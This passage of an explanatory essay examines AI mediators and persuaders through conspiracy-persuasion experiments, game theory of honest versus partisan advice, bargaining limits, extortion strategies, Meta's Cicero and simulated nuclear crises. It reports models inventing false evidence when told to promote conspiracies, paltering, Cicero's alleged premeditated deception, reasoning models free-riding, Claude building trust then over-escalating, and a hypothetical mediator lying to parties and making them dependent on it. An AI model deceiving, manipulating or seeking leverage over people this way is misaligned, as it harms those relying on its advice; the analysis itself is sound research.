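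Every participant who had heard the AI argue for a conspiracy then learned that it had probably misled them, and talked to a new instance of GPT-4o that rebutted its false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level. The participant worried about aircraft ended at 10%. However, the correction came within minutes, from a system that had access to the whole earlier conversation and the first AI's instructions. Alder, deceived by a private message about Birch's ceiling, would not know there was anything to correct.

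### What an instruction to be truthful changed

In the third study, the researchers used the standard GPT-4o, removed the permission to invent evidence, and told the model always to use accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracies fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. It raised belief by 4.55 points, down from 11.9, but lowered belief by 10.98 points, about the same as before.

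Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI was supposed to promote the conspiracy but did not. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When the researchers read 60 of them, they found that the AI often began to argue against the theory as it laid out accurate facts. The rest of the drop came from weaker arguments. Even when the AI did try to promote the conspiracy, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect.

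This is the clearest sign so far that a constraint can favour one use of a skill over another. One change to the model's instructions removed more than half of its power to mislead and left its knowledge, fluency and power to correct intact. Holding an AI to human speed and length, by contrast, would probably weaken honest and dishonest persuasion alike. Developers can therefore tilt how an ability is used, which is consistent with the premise that nothing in the ability itself fixes its use. If someone deleted the instruction, GPT-4o could still promote conspiracies as well as before.

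The size of the tilt is less certain. The researchers did not preregister the third study's analysis, and the fall from 11.9 to 4.55 compares separately recruited groups whose average ages were about 59 and 48. The comparison within the third study is firmer, because the researchers randomly assigned people to hear the case for or against, and debunking was clearly more persuasive.

Conspiracy theories are also a favourable case for this kind of rule. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories as false, so an instruction to be accurate favoured one side. The settlements available to Alder and Birch are not true or false, and an AI could argue for a lopsided one without saying anything inaccurate. The rule would have stopped it from inventing Birch's £630,000 ceiling and the Friday deadline, but not from dwelling on Alder's legal costs and passing over Birch's.

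Paltering may account for the remaining 4.55 points. Costello and colleagues think the constrained model misled people by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context, and combining true claims to imply a false conclusion. In each of the first three studies, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. Some of these increases may come from the few false claims that remained, so the exact effect of paltering is unknown. Paltering is also harder to police than lying, because a fact-checker who examines one sentence at a time will find nothing to flag.

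### Why a removable instruction is weak protection

The fourth study used the permissive instructions again, with four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The table shows what happened in all four studies when the researchers told the AI to promote a conspiracy.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it tried | Share of supporting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
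| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 97% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | 97% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 85% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the instructions and raised belief in the conspiracy more than GPT-4o had. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy, so people who talked to it ended up believing it less. Its prompt didn't tell it to be accurate, which shows that a developer's training or safeguards can give a powerful model something like the third study's constraint.

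The study also found one protection on the human side. Participants drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the proportion who would share a post in favour of the conspiracy by about 24 percentage points, while the most effective promoter, Claude Opus 4.6, raised it by only about 9 points, which could be chance. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe, but a mediator who wants to cheat Alder only needs to change Alder's private beliefs.

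An accuracy rule that exists only as an instruction protects people from models that mislead when nobody wants them to. It does little against someone who wants to mislead, because whoever deploys the AI usually writes its instructions. In the pump dispute, that could be Birch's parent company, which stands to gain from the lie. The company could leave the rule out, and Alder would see the same polite messages either way. A rule trained into the model is harder to remove, though the first study shows that someone with the right access can strip safeguards from a model through further training. The protection is strongest when neither party to the dispute controls the model, or when both can inspect the instructions and confirm which model received them.

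## Mediators and manipulators in game theory

A rule of accuracy protects Alder only if Alder knows that the AI follows it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to work out how much such knowledge matters. Theorists treat an adviser as a rule that turns facts into messages, and ask what the rule can get people to do. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) treats a mediator who advises several players and a partisan who tries to persuade one listener as special cases of a single problem. The same kind of condition limits both, and each picks the permitted outcome that best suits its own goal.

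### Advice that each side wants to follow

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, plan a joint bid for a public contract. Each can yield, by offering to share the lead, or dare, by insisting on leading alone. In the table, Alder's payoff comes first.

| | Birch yields | Birch dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alder yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Alder dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

This is the game of Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses the same payoffs. The firms' combined payoff is highest if both yield, but if Alder expects Birch to yield, it can earn 7 by daring. Without a mediator, the game has three equilibria, meaning combinations of choices in which neither firm gains by changing only its own. In two of them, one firm dares and the other yields. In the third, each firm dares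 with probability 1/3 and earns 4.67 on average, but one time in nine both dare and the bid collapses.

Now an AI mediator draws an outcome at random. It draws "both yield" half the time, and "only Alder dares" and "only Birch dares" a quarter of the time each. It privately tells each firm only its own part. Both firms know the odds. If both follow the advice, each averages 5.25 (half of 6, plus a quarter of 7, plus a quarter of 2).

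Alder has to decide whether to follow the advice, and the advice itself tells it something about Birch.

- If Alder hears "dare", it knows that Birch heard "yield", because the mediator never tells both to dare. Daring earns 7 and yielding earns 6, so Alder dares.
- If Alder hears "yield", there is a two-in-three chance that Birch heard "yield" too. Yielding earns 4.67 on average (two-thirds of 6 plus a third of 2). Daring also earns 4.67 (two-thirds of 7 plus a third of 0), so Alder has no reason to disobey.

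A recommendation works only if each party, given what it reveals, does at least as well by following it as by doing anything else. Bergemann and Morris call this condition obedience. Let *p* be the chance that the mediator draws "both yield" and *q* the chance that it draws "only Birch dares". Alder obeys "yield" only if 6*p* + 2*q* is at least 7*p*, so *p* can be at most twice *q*. The mediator above is at that limit, and no obedient rule gives the two firms a higher total.

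When everyone knows the payoffs, as in this game, a rule that passes the test is a correlated equilibrium. In Aumann's example, the three outcomes are equally likely. Each firm expects only 5, but a firm told to yield expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from daring, so it would still yield if the mediator had its payoffs slightly wrong. A mediator who was unsure of the payoffs might prefer this rule.

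This works only if the mediator keeps each firm's advice secret from the other. If Alder could see Birch's advice, it would dare every time Birch was told to yield. A public announcement could only move the firms between the three equilibria, which give them at most 4.67 each on average. An honest mediator therefore withholds information, but both firms know that it does and know the probabilities it uses to choose its advice.

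### The same conditions with a different goal

Suppose instead that the mediator serves only Alder. It tells Alder to dare and Birch to yield every time, so Alder earns 7 and Birch earns 2. This advice passes the same test, because once Birch knows that Alder will dare, it earns 2 by yielding and nothing by daring.

Bergemann and Morris solve such problems in two steps. They first find every outcome that satisfies obedience, then pick the one the adviser likes best. The adviser's preferences matter only in the second step, so anyone who has worked out how to give fair advice already knows most of what they need to give partisan advice. Within this model, that supports the premise that an ability does not determine how it is used.

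The partisan mediator has not misled Birch, however, if Birch knows the rule. If Birch has enough bargaining power, it might refuse such a mediator and play without one. The mediator would then gain by advertising the fair rule and secretly using the partisan one. Birch would hear "yield", believe that Alder was probably yielding too, expect 4.67 and get 2. Birch could detect the deception only from a record of many messages, because "yield" is also the most common advice under the fair rule. Ten "yield" messages in a row would occur about 6% of the time under that rule.

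A lying mediator therefore faces a looser condition than an honest one, because its advice only has to look worth following given what Birch *believes* about the rule. To exploit this, it must keep a false account believable, a skill the honest broker in the pump dispute never practised.

### A prosecutor who reports everything

Persuasion can favour the persuader even when nobody lies. The main example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, and convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, but the judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full result.

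The prosecutor's best investigation returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so it returns "guilty" for 30 of each. The judge sees that a "guilty" result is right half the time, which is just enough for her to convict.

| Investigation, per 100 defendants | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
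|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| One that always finds the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent. She is right no more often than if she had acquitted everyone without a hearing. An adviser working for the judge would face the same obedience condition but would choose the investigation that always finds the truth.

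The duty to report honestly helps the prosecutor. If he could report whatever he liked, he would always report "guilty", the judge would ignore him, and he would convict nobody. Dafoe and colleagues warned that the ability to make commitments makes threats credible as well as promises, and here it makes a partisan credible. Binding an AI mediator to a rule is therefore not enough to make it safe, because the rule may be slanted.

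The prosecutor also has to understand the judge. If she actually convicts only when she is at least 60% sure of guilt, his investigation leads to no convictions, and he would have to cut the false results from 30 to 20 to win 50 convictions. Robertson studied judges who dread convicting the innocent, and found that the prosecutor benefits only if he does not underestimate that dread. He also needs to know the judge's starting beliefs. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If judges convict when they are at least 50% sure, that conviction rate is consistent with any rate of guilt from 20% to 70%. The mediator in Chicken needs similar knowledge of both firms' payoffs, so in these models the honest adviser and the partisan both have to model the minds of those they advise.

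What a listener already knows can limit a persuader, but weak information may not limit them at all. In an example from Bergemann and Morris, a government wants a firm to invest whether or not the project is good. Good and bad projects are equally common, and a good one earns the firm 0.55 while a bad one loses it 1. If the firm knows nothing more, the government can get it to invest in every good project and 55% of the bad ones. The same is true if the firm has its own information that is right 60% of the time, because information that weak would not change the firm's decision by itself. The government starts to lose influence only when the firm's information is right about 65% of the time, and loses all of it when the firm knows the truth. Alder's vague suspicions about Birch's finances might likewise give Alder no more protection than knowing nothing.

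### What separates the two roles

If an honest mediator and a manipulator can make the same calculations, they differ in other ways, such as their goals, which are hard to infer from any single message.

Another is whether the people being advised know the rule. A lone listener, such as the judge, who knows the rule and reasons correctly can't end up worse off on average than with no advice, because she can ignore the advice. This guarantee doesn't hold with two parties. Birch knew the partisan rule and still earned 2, compared with the 4.67 it could have averaged without a mediator. Publishing an AI mediator's instructions would therefore protect Alder and Birch from deception but not from a biased plan that both had reason to follow.

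The last difference is whether anyone can check the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't distort or conceal a result once he has it. Bergemann and Morris concede that assuming such commitment "may be problematic in many settings". Kamenica (2019) describes a partial substitute, a model in which the persuader openly chooses how much to find out and then decides which verifiable findings to reveal. The outcomes are the same as under full commitment, because a listener who knows what the persuader looked for can treat silence as bad news. Alder had no such protection in the pump dispute, since it couldn't read the AI's instructions or verify that Birch's board had set a ceiling of £630,000.

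### Why an honest mediator must lose some good deals

The mediator in Chicken knew what each outcome was worth to both firms. Real mediators usually have to ask, and people have reasons to distort their answers. Roger Myerson's work on communication in games therefore deals with mediators who must give people reasons both to tell the truth and to follow advice. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) worked out how much of the gains from trade may be lost when a buyer and a seller must be given reasons to be honest.

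Suppose the owner of a used pump and a potential buyer each value it at between £0 and £100. Every value is equally likely, and each person knows only their own. A sale is worthwhile whenever the buyer values the pump more. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale if both people are free to walk away and no outsider adds money. The theorem applies whenever the two ranges overlap, so that neither side can be sure a deal exists. If both knew a price that suited them, they could trade at that price.

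A buyer who would pay £60 gains by claiming a lower limit, and a seller gains by claiming a higher minimum price. A mediator can make honesty worthwhile by giving honest people better prices, but the sales don't bring in enough money to fund these better prices. In this example, an outsider would have to contribute an average of £16.67 per pair, equal to the average gain from trade.

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had analysed a simple procedure for such a sale, in which both sides name a price at the same time and split the difference if the buyer's price is higher. A seller who values the pump at £40 does best to ask £51.67, and a buyer who values it at £60 does best to offer £48.33, so they miss a deal worth £20 between them. Sales go through only when the buyer values the pump at least £25 more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that for this example no other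 procedure does better on average.

A cleverer AI can't get round this limit by bargaining more skilfully. A mediator could reproduce the results of any bargaining procedure by asking both people for their true values and then making the moves each would have made. This result, called the revelation principle, lets one proof cover every kind of bargaining. An AI could do better if it learned the true values some other way, such as from company records, but those values are also what a manipulator would most like to know.

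The table shows how much each arrangement achieves in the pump example.

| Who runs the sale | Worthwhile sales completed | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator bound to the best rule | 56% | 84% |
| A fixed price of £50 | 50% | 75% |
| A broker who maximises its own profit | 25% | 50% |

The best rule blocks almost half the worthwhile sales but loses only a sixth of the gain, because the blocked sales are the least valuable. The broker allows a sale only if the gap is at least £50, and keeps half the gain from those sales. Like the honest mediator, the broker must ensure that both people are willing to take part and to report truthfully.

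Under the best rule, a mediator who learns that the seller's value is £40 and the buyer's is £60 has to refuse the deal. A mediator who cares about them will want to break the rule. *Bilateral trade with a benevolent intermediary* (Eilat and Pauzner, 2021) studies a mediator who wants only to maximise the parties' gains and can't promise to refuse a deal known to be good. The parties would expect the mediator to give in, so they would shade their reports. The mediator does best by asking only rough questions, to avoid learning exactly which deals are good. In the pump example, this does no better than the fixed price. Eilat and Pauzner point out that a separate institution or a "hard-wired machine" could stick to the rule. Blind bidding, in which software compares secret offers by a fixed formula, comes close to this. A language model that reads everything and judges each case seems closer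 to the benevolent mediator.

The mediator could also solve the problem by lying, telling the seller that the buyer's limit is £50 and the buyer that the seller won't accept less than £50. Each would gain £10, and they might never discover the lie. So an honest mediator faces a constant temptation to mislead people for their own good.

The theorem has limits. *Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2024) reports that Deng and colleagues proved in 2022 that some procedure always secures at least a fixed share of the possible gain. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that every worthwhile sale can go through if people's demand for the item depends on how rich they are and their private information doesn't affect their preferences too strongly. Large markets also come close to full efficiency, but two firms settling a dispute don't have a large market.

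### When a biased mediator is the credible one

If mediators are tempted to lie, sensible people will discount what they say. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, asked which mediators people should believe when urged to concede. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) models a dispute in which one side holds something that the other may be willing to fight for. The holder doesn't know how willing the other side is. The mediator has imperfect information about this from its own sources, and tells the holder something before the holder makes an offer.

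A mediator who wants only to avoid a fight will always say that the other side is ready to fight, because a frightened holder offers more, which makes peace more likely. The holder knows this, so the warning carries no information. A mediator who wants the holder to keep as much as possible is more believable when it gives a warning, because it would say so if it thought the other side was bluffing. Kydd found that this bias has to be large enough to outweigh the mediator's wish to avoid a fight, but not so large that the mediator would never advise a concession.

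Kydd illustrates this with two cases. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, sent word to Argentina's ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig favoured Britain and Galtieri didn't believe it. In 1999, when Russia had information that NATO was preparing a ground invasion, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. Slobodan Milosevic, whom Russia had supported, accepted NATO's terms. Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which the threat of invasion mattered little. He also cites a study by Christopher Gelpi of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which states that challenged others got worse results when the mediator was their ally. That fits the model, since a mediator should be better at persuading the side it favours to give way.

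The model covers only one of a mediator's jobs, warning one side about the other's resolve. It also assumes that the mediator has independent information, because parties who bluff to each other will bluff to the mediator too. It still bears on whether bluffing in private meetings works, because Alder should take a claim about Birch's ceiling seriously only from an AI that would rather see Alder paid more. One mediator can't usually favour both sides, although Kydd allows an exception when there are several issues and the mediator agrees with each side on a different one.

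### Real conversation is not a fixed rule

All these models greatly simplify talk. The prosecutor chooses his investigation before he knows anything about the defendant, and the judge can calculate exactly what each result means, whereas a mediator asks questions and changes course. In the LessWrong post *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist who considered using Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to study persuasive AI objected that listing all the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. For example, nobody could list in advance everything that Birch might need from Alder, and the spare pumps came up only because the AI asked.

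Theorists have partly answered the objection about improvisation. *Information design in multi-stage games* extends the theory to exchanges with many stages, including bargaining between two people, but the theory still needs a complete list of what might happen. Bergemann and Morris suggest reading the models as limits on what information can achieve, whether or not a real adviser follows a rule. Aumann proved that if players start from the same beliefs and each makes the best choice given what they know, their choices form a correlated equilibrium. If Alder and Birch met those conditions and their payoffs stayed the same, no mediator, however eloquent, could talk them into both yielding every time.

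People reason less well than the models assume, which is a reason to worry more about manipulation than the models alone would justify. Moore and colleagues found that o3 often persuaded people in conversations that would hardly ever have swayed a rational bot. The models also don't capture some of what honest mediators do. Discovering the spare pumps changed what the firms could agree on, and leaving out insults changed how angry they were.

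An AI mediator may still resemble a fixed rule more than a human mediator does. The Habermas Machine goes through the same steps with every group, and a company can run one model with the same instructions in thousands of disputes. The model's replies vary, but testers can estimate the pattern. For example, they could run the pump dispute many times with the two firms' names and positions swapped, and check whether the advice swaps too.

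## Planning around other agents' responses

Testers can learn an AI mediator's habits by running the pump dispute hundreds of times, and Alder and Birch can learn them too. A firm that knows how the AI turns confidences into proposals will start choosing what to confide to get the proposal it wants. The AI then has to plan for people who are adjusting their behavior to its own. Anyone who bargains with such people, cheats them or wants power over them has to do the same.

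### Predicting someone who is predicting back

Suppose Alder has two warehouses and a batch of faulty pumps that its sales director wants to hide. Each week Birch sends an inspector, who has time to visit only one warehouse. If she visits the north warehouse 70% of the time, Alder's best response (the choice that does best against the other side's likely behaviour) is to keep the pumps in the south one.

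But the inspector learns, and if she goes wherever the pumps have turned up most often, she is reasoning at level 0. Alder reasons at level 1 if it models that inspector and moves the pumps north once she has found them in the south. An inspector at level 2 expects the move and goes north. At each level above 0, the reasoner models someone one level down, and in principle there is no highest level.

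Alder could also plan several weeks ahead, letting the inspector find trivial faults in the south warehouse each week until she stopped checking the north one. This is opponent shaping. It can also be benign, as when a supplier reports its own faults so promptly that its customer learns to trust it.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had language models play a two-choice game of hide-and-seek against programs that reason at known levels. Because they knew the programs' rules, they could compare a model's forecasts with each opponent's actual beliefs and likely moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the best reply in 66.7% of decisions by itself and in 96.3% when told what the opponent believed. It was poor at working out those beliefs. In another test, the squared error of the beliefs it reported was more than twice that of a constant guess.

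The first comparison covers only 54 decisions, and a yes-or-no choice reveals little about the person making it. Still, the pattern matches what Moore and colleagues found with o3, an older model, which persuaded well when it knew what the target was thinking but failed against wary targets when it had to find out by asking.

Memory may help an AI build a picture of its opponents. In *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), three copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, played poker in sessions of 100 hands, and in some sessions they could keep notes between hands. One agent wrote that a player called Doyle folded under pressure late in a hand, then bet heavily on weak cards until Doyle folded. Bluffs aimed at a particular opponent's habits appeared in 18.2% of hands when the agents had both notes and poker advice, in 11.6% with notes alone, and in none without notes. Ordinary bluffs appeared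 in every condition.

The perfect separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only five sessions per condition, AI judges did the scoring, and agents without a notebook leave less written evidence of what they think of others. The notes were also unreliable. Of 56 descriptions of opponents, 55.4% matched how the opponent played, which is hardly better than a coin toss. A mediator that kept notes from one dispute to the next might remember Birch's planting season, which would help everyone, but it might also carry a wrong idea of Alder's honesty into every later case.

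### Why a good bargainer wants a better outside option

A bargainer can also gain by changing the situation the other side must respond to. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked how two rational people would divide a gain if they were equally skilled and each knew what the other wanted. He showed that only one division meets a few reasonable conditions, such as leaving no possible gain unclaimed and treating people in identical positions identically. That division maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. When they are dividing money or points, each side in effect receives the value of its outside option plus half of the rest.

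Suppose two firms, A and B, are dividing 100 points, and each has an outside option of 20, which it gets if the talks fail. They split the remaining 60 equally, so each gets 50, a gain of 30. The product of their gains is 900, compared with 800 for a split of 60 and 40. A can do better by raising its own outside option or lowering B's before the talks.

| Situation | A's outside option | B's outside option | Left to share | A gets | B gets |
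|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| A cuts B's outside option | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| A raises its own | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

The total is 100 in every row, so neither move creates any value. Each move still gives A 10 more points, because A gains half a point for every point it adds to the gap between the two options.

In the pump dispute, Nash's division would put the settlement at £750,000, midway between Alder's floor of £600,000 and Birch's ceiling of £900,000. If Birch could drag out a trial so that Alder's legal costs doubled to £300,000 while its own stayed the same, Alder's floor would fall to £450,000 and the settlement to £675,000. Birch would save £75,000 without going to trial.

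An AI that bargains for someone therefore has a reason to seek power whatever its client wants. Money, allies and alternative suppliers improve its own outside option, and a hold over the other side worsens that side's outside option. Some of this is ordinary commerce, since a firm does no wrong to its first customer by finding a second. Damaging the other side's alternatives is closer to coercion, but it improves the AI's bargaining position just as much. A neutral mediator gets none of the 100 points, so it lacks this reason unless it profits from remaining the intermediary. The AI that made Alder and Birch dependent on it did so by steadily worsening their alternative of dealing with each other directly.

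Nash's model fits better when talks might collapse against both sides' wishes, as they easily could between two angry firms, than when the sides simply take turns making offers until one accepts. In the second case, an outside option of 20 or 40 may change nothing, because nobody believes a threat to walk away from 50 points to collect 40.

### Extortion and generosity with the same tools

Power can also come from the way a player responds over time. Suppose Alder and Birch trade every month, and each can either deal fairly (cooperate) or cut corners (defect). If both cooperate, each earns 3. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. In this game, called the prisoner's dilemma, each firm does better in a single month by defecting, whatever the other does. When the game repeats and nobody knows when it will end, cooperation can last because each firm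 can punish the other's defection later. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move.

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma who looks only at the previous round can fix the relationship between the two sides' long-run scores, whatever the other side does. They described one use of this as enforcing "a unilateral claim to an unfair share of rewards", in a passage quoted in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013). Both players' gains are measured above 1, the score for mutual defection, and the extortioner makes its own gain a fixed multiple of the other player's. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) defines extortion as using a multiple greater than 1. When the multiple is exactly 1, the strategy can be viewed as tit-for-tat,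 according to *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks*.

Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found that a different baseline turns the same formula into something kinder. The generous strategies in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) start from 3, the score for mutual cooperation. If the scores fall short of 3, the generous player takes the larger share of the loss. With a factor of 3, the formula gives these two sets of rules, among others:

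| What happened last month | Chance that the extortioner cooperates | Chance that the generous player cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 85% | 100% |
| It cooperated and the other defected | 50% | 65% |
| It defected and the other cooperated | 27% | 42% |
| Both defected | 0% | 15% |

Against someone who always cooperates, this extortioner defects in 4 months out of 11. It averages 3.73 (seven-elevenths of 3 plus four-elevenths of 5), while the other player averages 1.91 (seven-elevenths of 3). The extortioner's gain over the baseline of 1 is therefore 2.73, three times the other player's 0.91. The generous player and the same cooperator would both average 3. Against someone who always defects, the generous player averages only 0.69 and the defector 2.23, but the defector would score more if it started cooperating.

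The extortioner's victim can raise its score only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. If it adjusts by trial and error, it will drift towards cooperating every time, which earns it 1.91, the most it can get. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) explains that the extortioner then earns more than it would from mutual cooperation. So the extortioner shapes what its opponent learns by following four fixed probabilities, without any idea of what the opponent believes. Theory of mind helps the victim because, as Press and Dyson pointed out, a player who recognises the scheme can hold out for a better share by refusing to go along, which lowers the extortioner's score more than its own.

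People do often refuse extortionate terms. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), volunteers played against either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous co-players, because people withheld cooperation even though it cost them money. In a later experiment, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that extortion paid better than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half the extortioners averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. One way to read the difference is that people are less inclined to punish a machine. If so, an AI could get away with terms that people would refuse from one another.

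Steady behaviour can also do good. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a few bots that sometimes acted at random helped groups of people coordinate. In other experiments it describes, players who always cooperated kept cooperation going among more selfish ones.

### Cicero, a planner that learned to talk

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, an AI that played the board game Diplomacy against people. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. Players need allies but often betray them, since no promise is binding. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

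Cicero joined a planning program to a language model:

1. It used the board and the messages so far to predict what every player would do.
2. It looked for better replies to those predictions, for itself and for the others, without straying far from how people actually play.
3. It picked its own moves, and moves that it wanted a partner to make.
4. The language model wrote messages to fit those moves, and filters removed any that were nonsense or likely to backfire.
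5. When replies arrived, it planned again.

Cicero's developers described it as largely honest with the players it spoke to. Peter Park and colleagues later accused it of premeditated deception. In their main example, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised England that it would help if anyone invaded there. Part of the dispute is about what honesty means for such a system. Cicero's messages were supposed to match its plan when it wrote them, but the plan could change afterward, and nothing made Cicero tell its partner. That could explain many broken promises without any intention to deceive, but it doesn't easily explain the promise to England, which Cicero made after agreeing to the move.

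Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, re-examined what talking had contributed to Cicero's play. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played alongside copies of Cicero, knowing that some of the players were machines. Before each round of talks, the people entered their planned moves. The researchers counted it as persuasion if a player then made an unplanned move that someone else had suggested. A program compared the promises in the messages with the final moves.

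| | Messages from people to people | Messages from Cicero to people |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at persuasion that worked | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Messages that broke a commitment | 1.5% | 0.76% |
| Messages that the reader took for a lie | 7.1% | 14.4% |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, though it persuaded human players about half as often as they persuaded each other. In a separate set of 180 games, copies of Cicero played one another, and only some of them could send messages. The most effective form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

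The figures on broken promises are unreliable because only about half the cases that the program flagged were real. The suspicion figure mainly reflects how bad the people were at spotting lies. They also lied more to Cicero than to each other, marking roughly 5% of their messages to it as lies (273 messages) and 2% of those to each other (45). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold a grudge. An AI mediator could face the same problem if the parties feel freer to mislead a machine.

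The main lesson for the shared-skills argument is that an AI can be much better at one of the three abilities than at another. Cicero was far better than its opponents at planning around their moves but worse than they were at persuading them. Its weakness at persuasion no longer represents AI in general, since Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that AI could out-persuade champion debaters. The gap between Cicero's abilities may also be a product of its design, which kept the planner separate from the language model. Today, a single model usually does both jobs, so it is less clear that a developer could improve one ability without changing the other.

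### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares models that reason at length before answering with similar models that do not. In one game, four players can each put points into a common pot, which doubles and is then shared equally. Each contributed point becomes two for the group but returns only half a point to the player who gave it. The table shows how often the models cooperated in 100 trials, in this game and in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

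| Models (without and with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Common pot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% and 16% | 96% and 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% and 3% | 100% and 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3% and 0% | 23% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ordinary and extended thinking | 100% and 96% | 99% and 93% |

Prompting GPT-4o to work through 15 steps before deciding cut its contributions to the pot from 96% to 33%, so reasoning itself seems to have had an effect. Groups of four then played the pot game for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding on their contributions, and GPT-4o contributed less often as the rounds went on.

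The textbook answer for a self-interested player who meets strangers only once is to keep the points, so the reasoning models may have treated the game as a puzzle and solved it. That explanation is weaker for the repeated game, although Li and Shirado deliberately left out how many rounds there would be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating with reasoning switched on, which suggests that the fall in cooperation depends on how developers train a model. All these results concern propensity, meaning what models chose to do with their own points, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

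In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, put newer models under more pressure. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each turn, each side forecast the other's next move, announced what it would do, and secretly chose an action, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

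The models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time. Claude's matched 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but when it took more serious action it usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adapt. Payne interprets this as building trust to exploit later, which would be a form of opponent shaping. Claude's private reasoning sometimes supports this interpretation, though an escalating crisis could produce the pattern even if Claude had not planned it.

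Forecasts of opponents' actions were good until the game's conditions changed. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's action by an average of 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000. GPT-5.2 lost all of these games against other models because it held back and the others learned to expect this. In games with a deadline, it won 75%. In one of them, Claude was close to victory with one turn left. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness and predicted a demonstration of nuclear force, but GPT-5.2 threatened a full strategic strike and won.

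No model ever chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a small gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation's random accidents escalated a less extreme choice.

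The results are poor evidence of how an AI would behave in a real crisis. The models were playing games with winners and losers, with no real country at stake. Some prompts described a leader as unpredictable or warned that the opportunity might not come again, and Payne had no human players for comparison. The results do show that models can track and exploit an opponent's reputation and still miss an agreement that would have spared both sides. A mediator needs to see when each side could safely give way, and none of these models tried giving way.

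### Cooperating and coordinating

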